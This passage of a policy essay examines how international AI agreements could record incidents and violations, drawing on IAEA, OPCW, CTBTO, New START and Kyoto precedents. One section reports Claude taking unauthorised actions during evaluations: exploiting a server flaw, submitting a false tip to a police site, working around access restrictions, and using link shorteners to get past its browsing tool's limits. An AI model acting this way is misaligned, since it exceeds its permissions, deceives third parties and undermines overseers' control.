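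It would therefore make sense for B to query A early, on fairly weak evidence, and to accuse A only on much stronger evidence. A query requires an explanation from A, while a false accusation could end the agreement for both states.

### Incidents and violations

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or behaves in a way it should not. A violation occurs when a party to an agreement breaks one of its rules. Secret training can be a violation even if it harms nobody, and a company can report a serious accident in a state that has fully complied with the agreement. The IAEA handles the two separately. Its Incident and Trafficking Database holds states' voluntary reports of smuggling and other events involving nuclear or radioactive material outside regulatory control, while findings against states go through its Board of Governors.

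An incident becomes a violation if the agreement required the state to prevent or report it and the state did not. Current reporting rules apply mainly to companies:

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | A serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or major disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
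| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| OECD common reporting framework | An event in which an AI system leads to harm | None | Whichever body adopts the framework |

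The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, created a shared format for incident reports but no legal duty to file them. The format has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, so that reports from different countries can be compared. The EU's rules also bind foreign companies that offer such models in the EU, so an American or Chinese developer may have to report to European authorities. But none of the three requires the American and Chinese governments to tell each other about an incident. The two governments' new incident channel could fill part of that gap if they agree on what counts as an incident.

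Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that AI developers could voluntarily publish more incident reports and known cases of misuse, much as some states tell the IAEA more than they must. Krawec rates the scheme's feasibility as medium because it depends on companies' willingness to take part.

### The company often has the first record

Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of action that its AI model, Claude, took without permission. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American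 federal, state or local agencies.

In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, filed as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

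The website had a copy of the message, but only Anthropic could readily connect it to an AI test. If Anthropic had kept no logs, or had said nothing, the tip would probably still have looked like ordinary spam. A shorter legal deadline might not have helped, because California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that searches its logs late also reports late. A false tip that injured nobody would probably not have met the Californian or European definition of a reportable incident anyway.

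Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It says it briefed the White House, notified every agency involved, and found minimal real-world impact. Outsiders can do little to check that assessment, because the report also leaves out many other details. An international record that relied on such disclosures would contain more incidents from candid companies than from secretive ones, and a state could look worse only because its companies reported more.

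### What an entry should contain

In A's case too, the most useful records belong to the company that runs the site. It knows which jobs ran on the 2,000 chips, who started them, and whether anyone repaired anything that week. B has the electrical readings. An entry in the violation record has to list these two kinds of evidence separately and show who supplied each.

The IAEA's Open Source Information System, an internal database of news reports, scientific papers and other public material, offers a partial model. As Krawec describes it, software tags each item with the country, facility, publisher and stage of nuclear fuel production, and predicts how relevant it is to safeguards. Analysts then confirm or discard the item and correct the tags. A violation record needs the same human check, but also more fields, because a relevant article may still be false. By 6 March, the entry for A might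 look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | A's inference-only declaration, and its duty to announce any other use in advance |
| Time | Noon on 3 March to noon on 5 March |
| Place | The declared site, with the positions of the 2,000 chips |
| Evidence | Hashes of the electrical readings, the alarm settings and the reference recordings |
| Source | B's sensors, which A allowed on its power cables |
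| Reply | "Maintenance"; no job or repair records supplied |
| Status | Unresolved anomaly |
| Confidence | High that the chips did undeclared work; moderate that they were training; low that A produced a new model |

The confidence field has three parts because the sensors support some of the three claims much better than others. An alarm from a monitor like Kimpson's shows only that the work was undeclared, and the monitor flagged a training run that discarded every update to the model. An engineer testing repaired chips might run that kind of job. The readings therefore fit both A's explanation and secret training.

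A could support its account with repair orders, job logs and the test program itself, which B could re-run in a secure facility. If this evidence withstands scrutiny, B would have to withdraw its suspicion of training, and the record keeper would add a new status and keep the old one. A might still have broken the smaller rule about announcing other uses. The IAEA likewise counts violations of the agreed reporting system as non-compliance.

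Safeguards agreements also require a state to send a special report if it loses more than a set amount of nuclear material, or if the seals and cameras guarding the material change unexpectedly. A similar rule for AI could have required A to announce on 2 March that it would test 2,000 chips for two days. A could have sent the same notice to cover up cheating, but B would then have had a specific claim to check while the chips were running.

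## What follows if one international body keeps the record?

The entry about A's 2,000 chips could go in a central record, which a single international body holds and controls. People most often suggest the IAEA as the model for AI, as the law professors Martin and Kelly (2025) note in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*.

### How the IAEA builds a file on a state

The agency combines three sources of information, which Krawec describes in detail. The state declares its nuclear material and activities, inspectors and instruments collect data at the sites, and analysts add whatever else they can find, including what one state reports about another. A state that lies in its declaration has to keep the lie consistent with the other two sources.

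The core of the file is a set of accounts. Each site lists all its nuclear material by type, amount, form and location, and inspectors check the list. The agency can then work out how much is missing:

unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − removals − closing stock

This method would suit chips. If A starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 4,000 and scraps 1,000, it should have 103,000. If inspectors count only 101,000, they know that 2,000 are missing. Chips are also easier to account for than plutonium dissolved in a tank, which inspectors can measure only approximately.

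Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container, and a camera may show who. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA checked more than 24,000 seals, ran nearly 1,400 cameras, carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

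Each year the IAEA draws a graded conclusion about each state. In 2024, 137 states had accepted both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. There was little change in 2026, with 75 states in the top grade and 63 still under evaluation, according to a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

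The IAEA can no longer draw a conclusion about some states. They signed a reduced agreement because they have so little nuclear material, and an old version of that agreement limits inspections too much.

An AI agency could use similar grades. "We found no breach at the declared sites" is a much weaker statement than "we believe there are no other sites". Judging by the nuclear figures, even states that cooperate could wait years for the stronger one.

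When IAEA staff find a problem, they report it to the Board of Governors, which can also request more information. In Iran's case, the Board requested a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of possible undeclared material, which the Director General delivered in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025).

### Who can read the file?

Most of the file is secret, even from most agency staff. A safeguards text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) forbids staff from disclosing commercial or industrial secrets to anyone except the Director General and colleagues the Director General has authorised.

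| Record | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|
| A state's declarations, and the measurements and camera recordings from its sites | That state and authorised IAEA staff |
| The detailed terms for inspecting a state | That state and the IAEA |
| Reports to the Board about a state's case | IAEA member states, and often the press |
| Yearly conclusions | Everyone |

The second row explains why the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, described a new agreement on inspections in Iran only "in general terms" in September 2025. He told the Board that the document was not public (IAEA, 2025). The press appears in the third row because confidential reports leak. Journalists saw the latest one on Iran on the day it was issued, 13 November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

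States also filter what reaches the agency. In the United States, a company can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to protect sensitive information that would otherwise go to the IAEA. The company must identify the passage and give its reasons, and the commission weighs the company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate. The NRC's *§ 95.36 Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency* is stricter about classified material, which a site may show to an inspector only with the commission's written authorisation. A central record of AI activity would probably have similar gaps, since no government would let its laboratories send everything abroad without reviewing it first.

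### Company secrets at the chemical weapons body

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has more experience with private industry, because it inspects commercial chemical plants. Its founding treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, includes an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, whose four parts cover the handling of information, the conduct of staff, the protection of sensitive sites during inspections, and what happens after a suspected leak.

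Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them until five years after they leave. Inspectors may report only facts that bear on compliance. Photographs or plans that they need for only one plant can stay locked up there.

That last rule would work even better for AI. A company could keep its training code on site and give the agency only a hash commitment, which inspectors could check the code against. A thief who broke into the agency's computers would get only hashes.

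The five-year secrecy period might also suit AI better than chemistry. A chemical process can stay valuable for decades, but few AI training methods from five years ago would help a rival now.

### What one body can do that separate states cannot

A central agency can compare declarations that no single state sees together. If Taiwan declares that it shipped 5,000 chips to State A and State A declares that it received 3,000, the agency has a discrepancy to investigate before anyone visits a site. It can also apply the same alarm threshold everywhere, so that the same pattern prompts a query in any country.

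A single international body also saves work. Without one, every pair of states in an agreement would have to inspect each other, and *n* members form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. That is one pair for two members, 190 for 20, and 18,145 for the 191 states where the IAEA works.

Past treaties fit this pattern. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) used a database at Uppsala University to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases and inspectors from an institution in 4.9%. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution in 47.4% of cases. The institutions were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as year-round cameras.

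Fewer than half of the multilateral mechanisms had institutional inspectors, so the precedent for using them in a multilateral AI treaty is weaker than Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest when they call it strong. The figures come from a two-day research event and show only what states agreed to, not which inspectors caught more cheating. If the first serious AI agreement is between just the United States and China, the figures are evidence for mutual inspection instead, because two rivals have nearly always inspected each other.

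The other argument for a central body is that its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. An American accusation against China, or the reverse, would sound like rivalry. A finding by staff from many countries at least doesn't come from one rival alone, although states have disputed findings by both the IAEA and the OPCW. The IAEA's safeguards workforce has more than 900 people from 95 countries, according to *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification* by Aparo, who heads that workforce.

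### What happens when the one body loses access

A central record can develop gaps when inspectors lose access, as happened in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspections stopped. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA Board criticized Iran for passing a law that put conditions on its cooperation. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported that the IAEA still could not inspect the damaged sites a year after the bombing.

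An interim peace accord that month seemed to allow inspectors to return. Grossi said they would first check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing, according to Tim Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Before the war, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Iran had not told the agency how much of the uranium survived or where it was. In November 2026, 17 months after the bombing, Reuters reported that inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites. The IAEA was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never let the agency inspect.

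The seals may still be useful after all that time, because an intact one would show that nobody had opened the container. Data centres have no good equivalent, because a chip that has stayed in its rack for 17 months could have trained several models.

If the central record fails, all the states that rely on it lose their information about violations at the same time. National intelligence can fill some of the gap, but smaller members may have no satellites or spies of their own.

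A central archive also attracts spies. In April 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers who, according to the Dutch government, had parked a car full of hacking equipment beside the OPCW's headquarters. An archive of chip locations and training code would be at least as tempting a target, and a spy on the staff might be able to get the records without hacking.

Members can also apply pressure through the budget. If an AI agency shared its costs on the UN's current scale, the United States would pay 22% and China about 20%. Either could damage the agency by paying late, without disputing any of its findings.

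The largest difference from the nuclear case is who would need to be inspected. The IAEA's strictest agreements apply to states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency modelled on this system would be strictest with the countries that matter least. To avoid this, it would need the United States and China to grant a kind of access that neither gives the IAEA.

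### Which IAEA tools would work on AI?

Krawec avoids the general argument about an "IAEA for AI" and instead goes through 24 of the agency's tools one by one. For each, the study looks for an AI equivalent, both for developing models and for computing hardware. It then asks how hard the tool would be to build, whether it needs several countries, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Three tools illustrate the range:

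| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public collection of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports | Developers publish more about compute use, safety tests and outside audits | Medium |
| Complete inventory of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

The open-source database scores highest because researchers could build it without permission from any state or company. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day, and each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day organizing the entries for a few countries. A small research group could probably handle that workload.

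The hardware inventory scores lowest because it requires a central authority with the power to demand it. This is a problem for the whole design, because a central record depends most on the inventory, which cannot exist until states have created the central body. The easiest tool would work without such a body. Krawec's ratings are one researcher's judgements rather than the results of trials, but this problem doesn't depend on the exact ratings.

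Krawec also recommends keeping the three streams of information: open sources, voluntary disclosures, and measurements by outsiders. That seems sensible even for a much smaller organisation, since analysts can notice contradictions between them before they have any right to enter a building.

### Proposals for an AI agency

#### The Uppsala design

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation rather than extra work for the IAEA. It would deal with companies much as the OPCW does. Its monitoring would be modelled on that of the nuclear test ban organisation, which uses a network of 337 facilities to detect explosions around the world. The main layer would be a Global AI Monitoring Network that collects data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the top sites routinely and other sites when something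 looked wrong.

The most unusual feature of the Uppsala design is an automatic right to inspect, which a strange enough computing pattern would trigger. Under older treaties, a state usually has to accuse another before a special inspection can happen, and no state wants to accuse a country with a powerful protector.

The threshold would have to be high. The 20-alarm rule from the previous section would produce one false trigger per site in about nine years, so a country with 180 sites like A's would still get about 20 false triggers a year.

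The proposal comes with warnings about staffing and speed. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it generally limits employment to seven years. Higher pay could solve part of the staffing problem. Paying 200 engineers $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, which is small compared with the price of the chips they would monitor. It may be harder to persuade member states to pay international inspectors several times what their own ministers earn.

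Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An AI agency would have to keep revising its rules, and a yearly conclusion could describe models that companies had already replaced.

#### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI also takes nuclear non-proliferation as its precedent, but its proposal is far more restrictive. The most detailed text for record-keeping is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and any later training of an existing model above 10^23. An International Superintelligence Agency would keep these records:

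| Record | What a state must supply | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of the chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days |
| Transfers | Notice of any planned move, which the agency may watch | 14 days before |
| Scrapped chips | Destruction under supervision, followed by a certificate | Before a chip leaves the register |
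| Training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations | All the training code, an estimate of the operations, and supervised access to the data | Before the run starts |

Broken chips count as working until the agency certifies that they have been destroyed. Otherwise, a state could report chips as scrap and move them to a secret site.

The agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it decided that a run broke the treaty. It would then have to give every member enough information to judge the matter independently. This is a good compromise because it protects the secrets of companies that comply without letting states use confidentiality to conceal violations. But members could not check the agency's decision that a run complied with the treaty.

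The draft would also make the archive very valuable, because the agency could ask for copies of the models during and after training as well as the code. The ban on training runs above 10^24 operations limits what a thief could gain, though researchers will be able to do more with that many operations as algorithms improve.

In an emergency, the agency's head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member Executive Council approved it. The draft would also forbid states from interfering with each other's satellites or hiding from them. All ten non-interference clauses in the Uppsala data come from bilateral treaties, so a multilateral one would be new.

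*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* presents the same basic plan as a way to halt dangerous AI progress while keeping today's safe uses. A government that rejects the halt could still copy the register.

#### Lighter designs

Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026) that states can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Their 2025 article proposed a narrow, binding treaty on the conditions under which companies develop the most advanced systems. The leading AI states could start the treaty among themselves and add detailed rules later.

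Martin and Kelly expect AI agreements to be far harder to verify than nuclear ones. They point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 parties despite similar verification problems and which they think has arguably reduced the danger. But the convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after joining. A binding AI rule without inspectors might likewise influence honest states but leave the violation record empty.

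Two other designs would give national bodies more of the work. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that an international agency could harmonise and monitor national rules. If the agency checked national regulators, company files could stay in their home countries. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would have a network of national AI safety institutes oversee audits, with the power to pause development. Both designs would leave less information in one place for thieves to steal, but each state would rely on a rival's regulator for much of the evidence.

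### A's case before a central agency

Now suppose the sensors on A's chips belong to an agency with MIRI's rules. At the speed assumed earlier, 2,000 chips perform 10^22 operations in about three and a half hours. If they were training, A should have reported the run in advance, because it passed the 10^22 reporting threshold at about half past three on the first afternoon. If A was adapting an existing model, it broke the 10^23 limit late the next evening.

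The chip register would not help, because none of the chips moved, but the agency's other files might. If A's engineers really replaced faulty chips, there should be a transfer notice for the new chips and a certificate for any faulty ones that A destroyed. The agency could also compare the electrical pattern with maintenance at similar sites in other countries, which B could not do alone.

If B formally raised the matter at noon on 5 March, A would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and until noon on 10 March to explain. B could then request a special inspection. Once a majority of the council agreed, A would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. They would arrive around 11 March at the earliest, six days after the suspicious work stopped, unless the agency already had people at the site.

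The agency's staff might find job logs that support A's story. The agency would then close the case, and B might never see the logs. If A offered only the word "maintenance" as an explanation, the staff could leave the entry as an unresolved anomaly and deny A the top grade at the end of the year. Every member would learn that A had lost its grade, but B would have to trust the agency about the reason.

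## What follows if the states exchange data and each keeps its own record?

If A sent its data straight to B, B would not have to trust an agency. In a shared record, the parties exchange data, and each keeps its own copy and draws its own conclusions. Nobody makes a finding that binds them all. States have tried versions of this for nuclear missiles, nuclear tests and carbon emissions.

### New START: two databases and a commission

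New START took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Twice a year, each side sent the other a database of its weapons, with their numbers, locations and technical characteristics. Between these exchanges, they notified each other of changes. A State Department summary divides these notifications into 43 types, one of which covered heavy bombers that had been outside their home country for more than 24 hours.

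Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START* reports 1,800 notifications in the treaty's first year. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* puts the total at 23,609 by 7 April 2022, or nearly six a day. The latest databases at that time listed 1,515 American warheads on 686 missiles and bombers, and 1,474 Russian warheads on 526.

Each side could test the other's database with up to 18 inspections a year. Every missile and bomber had its own number, which inspectors could compare with the database. They could also pick a missile at random and count its warheads. If a tenth of one side's missiles carried extra warheads, ten random checks would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile.

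The two sides took questions to a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which normally met twice a year. It had no judge, so it could settle a question only if both sides agreed. For example, Russia complained that it could not verify that launchers the Americans had converted to other uses would never carry nuclear weapons again. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* points out that the treaty did not require irreversible conversion. The two sides were still discussing Russia's complaint in 2019, eight years after the treaty took effect.

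#### How the exchange stopped

The inspections stopped first, in March 2020, when both sides paused them because of the pandemic. The notifications continued, even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That August, Russia blocked the return of inspectors, and in November it postponed the commission's meeting (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2024). The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation a month later, and Russia did not send the database due in March.

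The United States retaliated by withholding the status and location of its own missiles, though it still gave notice of test launches, according to Inside Defense. It also stopped sharing measurements from those launches. The State Department (2023) explained that the two sides had to agree in the commission each year on how many launches to cover, and Russia refused to meet. Russia's refusal therefore blocked this exchange as well. The American response punished Russia but did not restore the data the United States had lost.

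New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reported the Kremlin's complaint in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday". Trump wants a new deal that includes China, but China has little reason to accept limits. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at just over 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. On 19 November, the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

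### The test-ban network: the same data for everyone

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and 187 states had signed it by February 2026. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, had 307 of its 337 planned monitoring facilities running by then. These facilities detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles or gases.

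A data centre in Vienna analyses the readings and sends them to the member states in raw and processed form, so a small country with no spies or satellites gets the same readings as the United States. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* stresses that the data belong to the members and that each state makes its own final judgement about a suspicious event.

#### One event, several readings

In February 2026, the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. American officials later estimated that the explosion was equivalent to 10 tons of TNT. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

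The CTBTO's network recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. On 6 February the organization's head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had recorded no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion. On 17 February he reported the two events and said that nobody could confidently determine their cause from those data alone. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) quotes both statements. They are compatible, but China could cite the first as clearing it, and the United States could cite the second as leaving the question open.

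The network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more, according to the CTBTO (2026). A cheating state can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a National Academies of Sciences estimate that muffling in rock makes an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-ton test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons.

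NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, independently found a small signal at the same time. The signal's wave pattern could fit an explosion, but earthquakes can produce similar patterns, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American allegation. Since NORSAR is not a party to the dispute, its uncertainty suggests that the data are ambiguous and that honest analysts could disagree about them.

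The treaty has further tools for such disputes, but members can't use them until it enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the State Department's Christopher Yeaw argued that the monitoring system cannot verify a ban on explosions of any size. He is right about the sensors, but the tools meant to help with smaller explosions are unavailable partly because the United States hasn't ratified the treaty.

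The two governments have since discussed the allegation quietly. CNN reported that the Trump administration had considered reciprocal visits to test sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied making that proposal, so accounts of the talks now conflict, as do accounts of the event.

#### Equal data, unequal analysis

States with equal access to data differ in their ability to use them. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment the United States ran with ordinary explosives to help it recognise muffled nuclear tests. Few other states could afford such an experiment. Since 2022, the CTBTO has tried to narrow the gap by offering training to all its members and equipment to the poorest (CTBTO, *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*).

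The gap could be wider for AI. Seismologists everywhere can practise on earthquakes, but a state without large data centres would have few examples of how AI training appears in power readings. If it received the readings from A's site, it might have to choose which rival's analysts to believe.

### The Kyoto log: automatic checks between national records

The Kyoto Protocol, an agreement on greenhouse gases, gave each of 38 industrialised countries a fixed number of tradable emission units, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Every country kept its own electronic registry of who held the units, and the UN climate secretariat ran a central program, the International Transaction Log, that checked transfers between registries.

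When a seller wanted to transfer units, its registry sent a proposal to the log, which checked it against a published list of rules. If the proposal passed, the registries completed the transfer. UNFCCC's *International Transaction Log* explains that if it failed, the log returned a code identifying the failed check, and the registry had to stop the transfer. The log, which held no units itself, also compared its records with the registries' so that the administrators could correct any differences.

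One rule stopped countries from selling units they would need later. UNFCCC's *Checks to be performed by the international transaction log* (2005) sets each country's reserve at 90% of its allowance for the five-year period or five times its latest annual emissions, whichever is lower. Suppose a country had an allowance of 500 million units and emitted 80 million tonnes a year. The two amounts would be 450 million and 400 million, so it would have to keep 400 million units. If it still had its whole allowance, the log would let it sell 100 million units but reject a sale of 120 million.

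The log could settle such cases instantly because it only did arithmetic on agreed figures. Countries reported their own emissions, expert teams reviewed the reports, and a compliance committee dealt with disputes and corrections. No automatic check could show whether a country had measured its emissions honestly.

A similar log could compare chip shipments automatically, in place of a central agency, and clear a transfer only if both national registries listed the same serial numbers. That would prevent double counting and catch many clerical errors. But unlike an emission unit, which is useful only inside the registries, a chip works even if it has never been listed in one.

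The log was also a single point of failure, even though each country kept its own record. The secretariat scheduled it to close on 31 March 2026. UNFCCC's *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol* warned that a disconnected registry would generally be unable to transfer or even cancel units unless its software was modified. The closure did little damage because the countries had already finished their Kyoto accounts.

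### How quickly could two rivals start?

States that exchange data and keep their own records can start quickly because they don't need to create an organisation or agree on who should run it. New START inspections began in April 2011, about two months after the treaty took effect, according to the Arms Control Association. The test-ban treaty, by contrast, had still not taken effect after 30 years. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the United States and Russia had already inspected each other under earlier treaties and knew what to count.

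The United States and China have no such history. They last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. A dispute unrelated to AI could end an exchange of AI data in the same way.

### National compliance reports

When no shared body can make a finding, governments publish their own. The US State Department regularly reports on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. In its August 2019 report, it said that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but did not call this a violation. In the terms used earlier, that was closer to an unresolved anomaly. The accusation of February 2026, about a different event, was an alleged breach. No body authorised by both countries made a non-compliance finding in either case.

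Such reports name the rule and record the accusation with a date, so readers can see how the accusation changes. But the accusing government chooses the evidence, keeps much of it secret, and decides how much space to give the reply and whether to list its own conduct.

Two national records can agree on what happened and still disagree on whether it was a violation. In its report on New START for 2024, the State Department (2025) accused Russia of refusing inspections, commission meetings, notifications and data updates. Russia didn't hide this but maintained that it had suspended the treaty, a suspension the State Department called "legally invalid". More sensors would not have helped, because the dispute was about law. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* adds that Russia made its own claims about American conduct, which Washington denied.

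An AI agreement could at least require each government to publish the other's replies beside its own accusations, and require both to use the same status labels. Readers in other countries could then see where the two accounts differ.

### What a US-China AI exchange would need

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is a small part of such a data exchange. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

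| New START | Possible AI version | Announced by the US and China by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Database twice a year | Data centres, chip numbers and declared uses | No |
| Notifications of changes | New sites, moved chips, large training runs | Only alerts about serious incidents |
| A number on every missile and bomber | Serial numbers of chips | No |
| Up to 18 inspections a year by each side | Visits to declared data centres | No |
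| Measurements from missile tests | Power readings, or hashes of a site's traffic | No |
| Joint commission | Regular and emergency meetings about compliance | Only a general dialogue on AI |

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the channel and the dialogue are better understood as confidence-building measures than as arms control, because they restrain nobody and include no verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. That description seems fair, and it makes the channel easier to accept. But if the channel is silent for six months, there may have been no incidents, or one side may not have reported them. When a database is due on a fixed date, as under New START, the other side notices at once if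 it doesn't arrive.

The volume of data would also be far greater than under New START. If owners in the two countries moved or scrapped a million chips a year and reported each one separately, they would generate more than 450 times New START's average yearly number of notifications. Software like the Kyoto log could handle most of them, and the commission would deal with those that failed a check.

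Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and on when to slow down. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, suggests watching for AI systems that do more AI research on their own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual jumps in computing. If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified steps.

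Some of these warning signs are easier for a rival to check than others. A rival could detect part of a jump in computing from satellite images and chip sales, but only the company knows how much of its research its AI does. Someone must also decide when a warning sign has appeared, and sharing a record doesn't give anyone that authority. The countries could instead agree on a threshold beforehand, as Kyoto did with the reserve. They might agree to pause certain work for 60 days if either side's declared training compute doubled within six months. This rule would work only if the declarations were honest, and a country close to the threshold would have a reason to under-report.

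Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and penalties severe enough that states are better off complying. New START did well at detection, since everyone knew when Russia stopped sending data, but the penalty was weak. Russia lost access to American data and apparently thought stopping was worth that loss.

The parties first need promises that someone can check, such as "this site trained no models between January and June" rather than "We will develop AI responsibly." In the Safe AI Forum paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn goals for AI into such concrete claims. They discuss three complementary ways to verify them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and consider how to develop the mechanisms so that both countries trust the research. They caution that the mechanisms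 vary in maturity and need further testing. A joint research project might be an easier first step than a joint database, because neither side would have to reveal where its chips are.

### A's case without an agency

Suppose the sensors flag 2,000 of the site's 100,000 chips in March, and A and B then have an exchange like the one in the table. Both states receive the same readings and exchange hashes of them at once. A's only explanation is still "maintenance".

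B can then use one of its yearly inspections without a majority vote or even a good reason, which is an advantage over the special inspection in the previous section. But its inspectors will still arrive too late to see the work, and they will learn little unless A shows them the job logs. A might have shown the logs to an agency, but it may refuse to show them to a rival, even if the logs would clear A.

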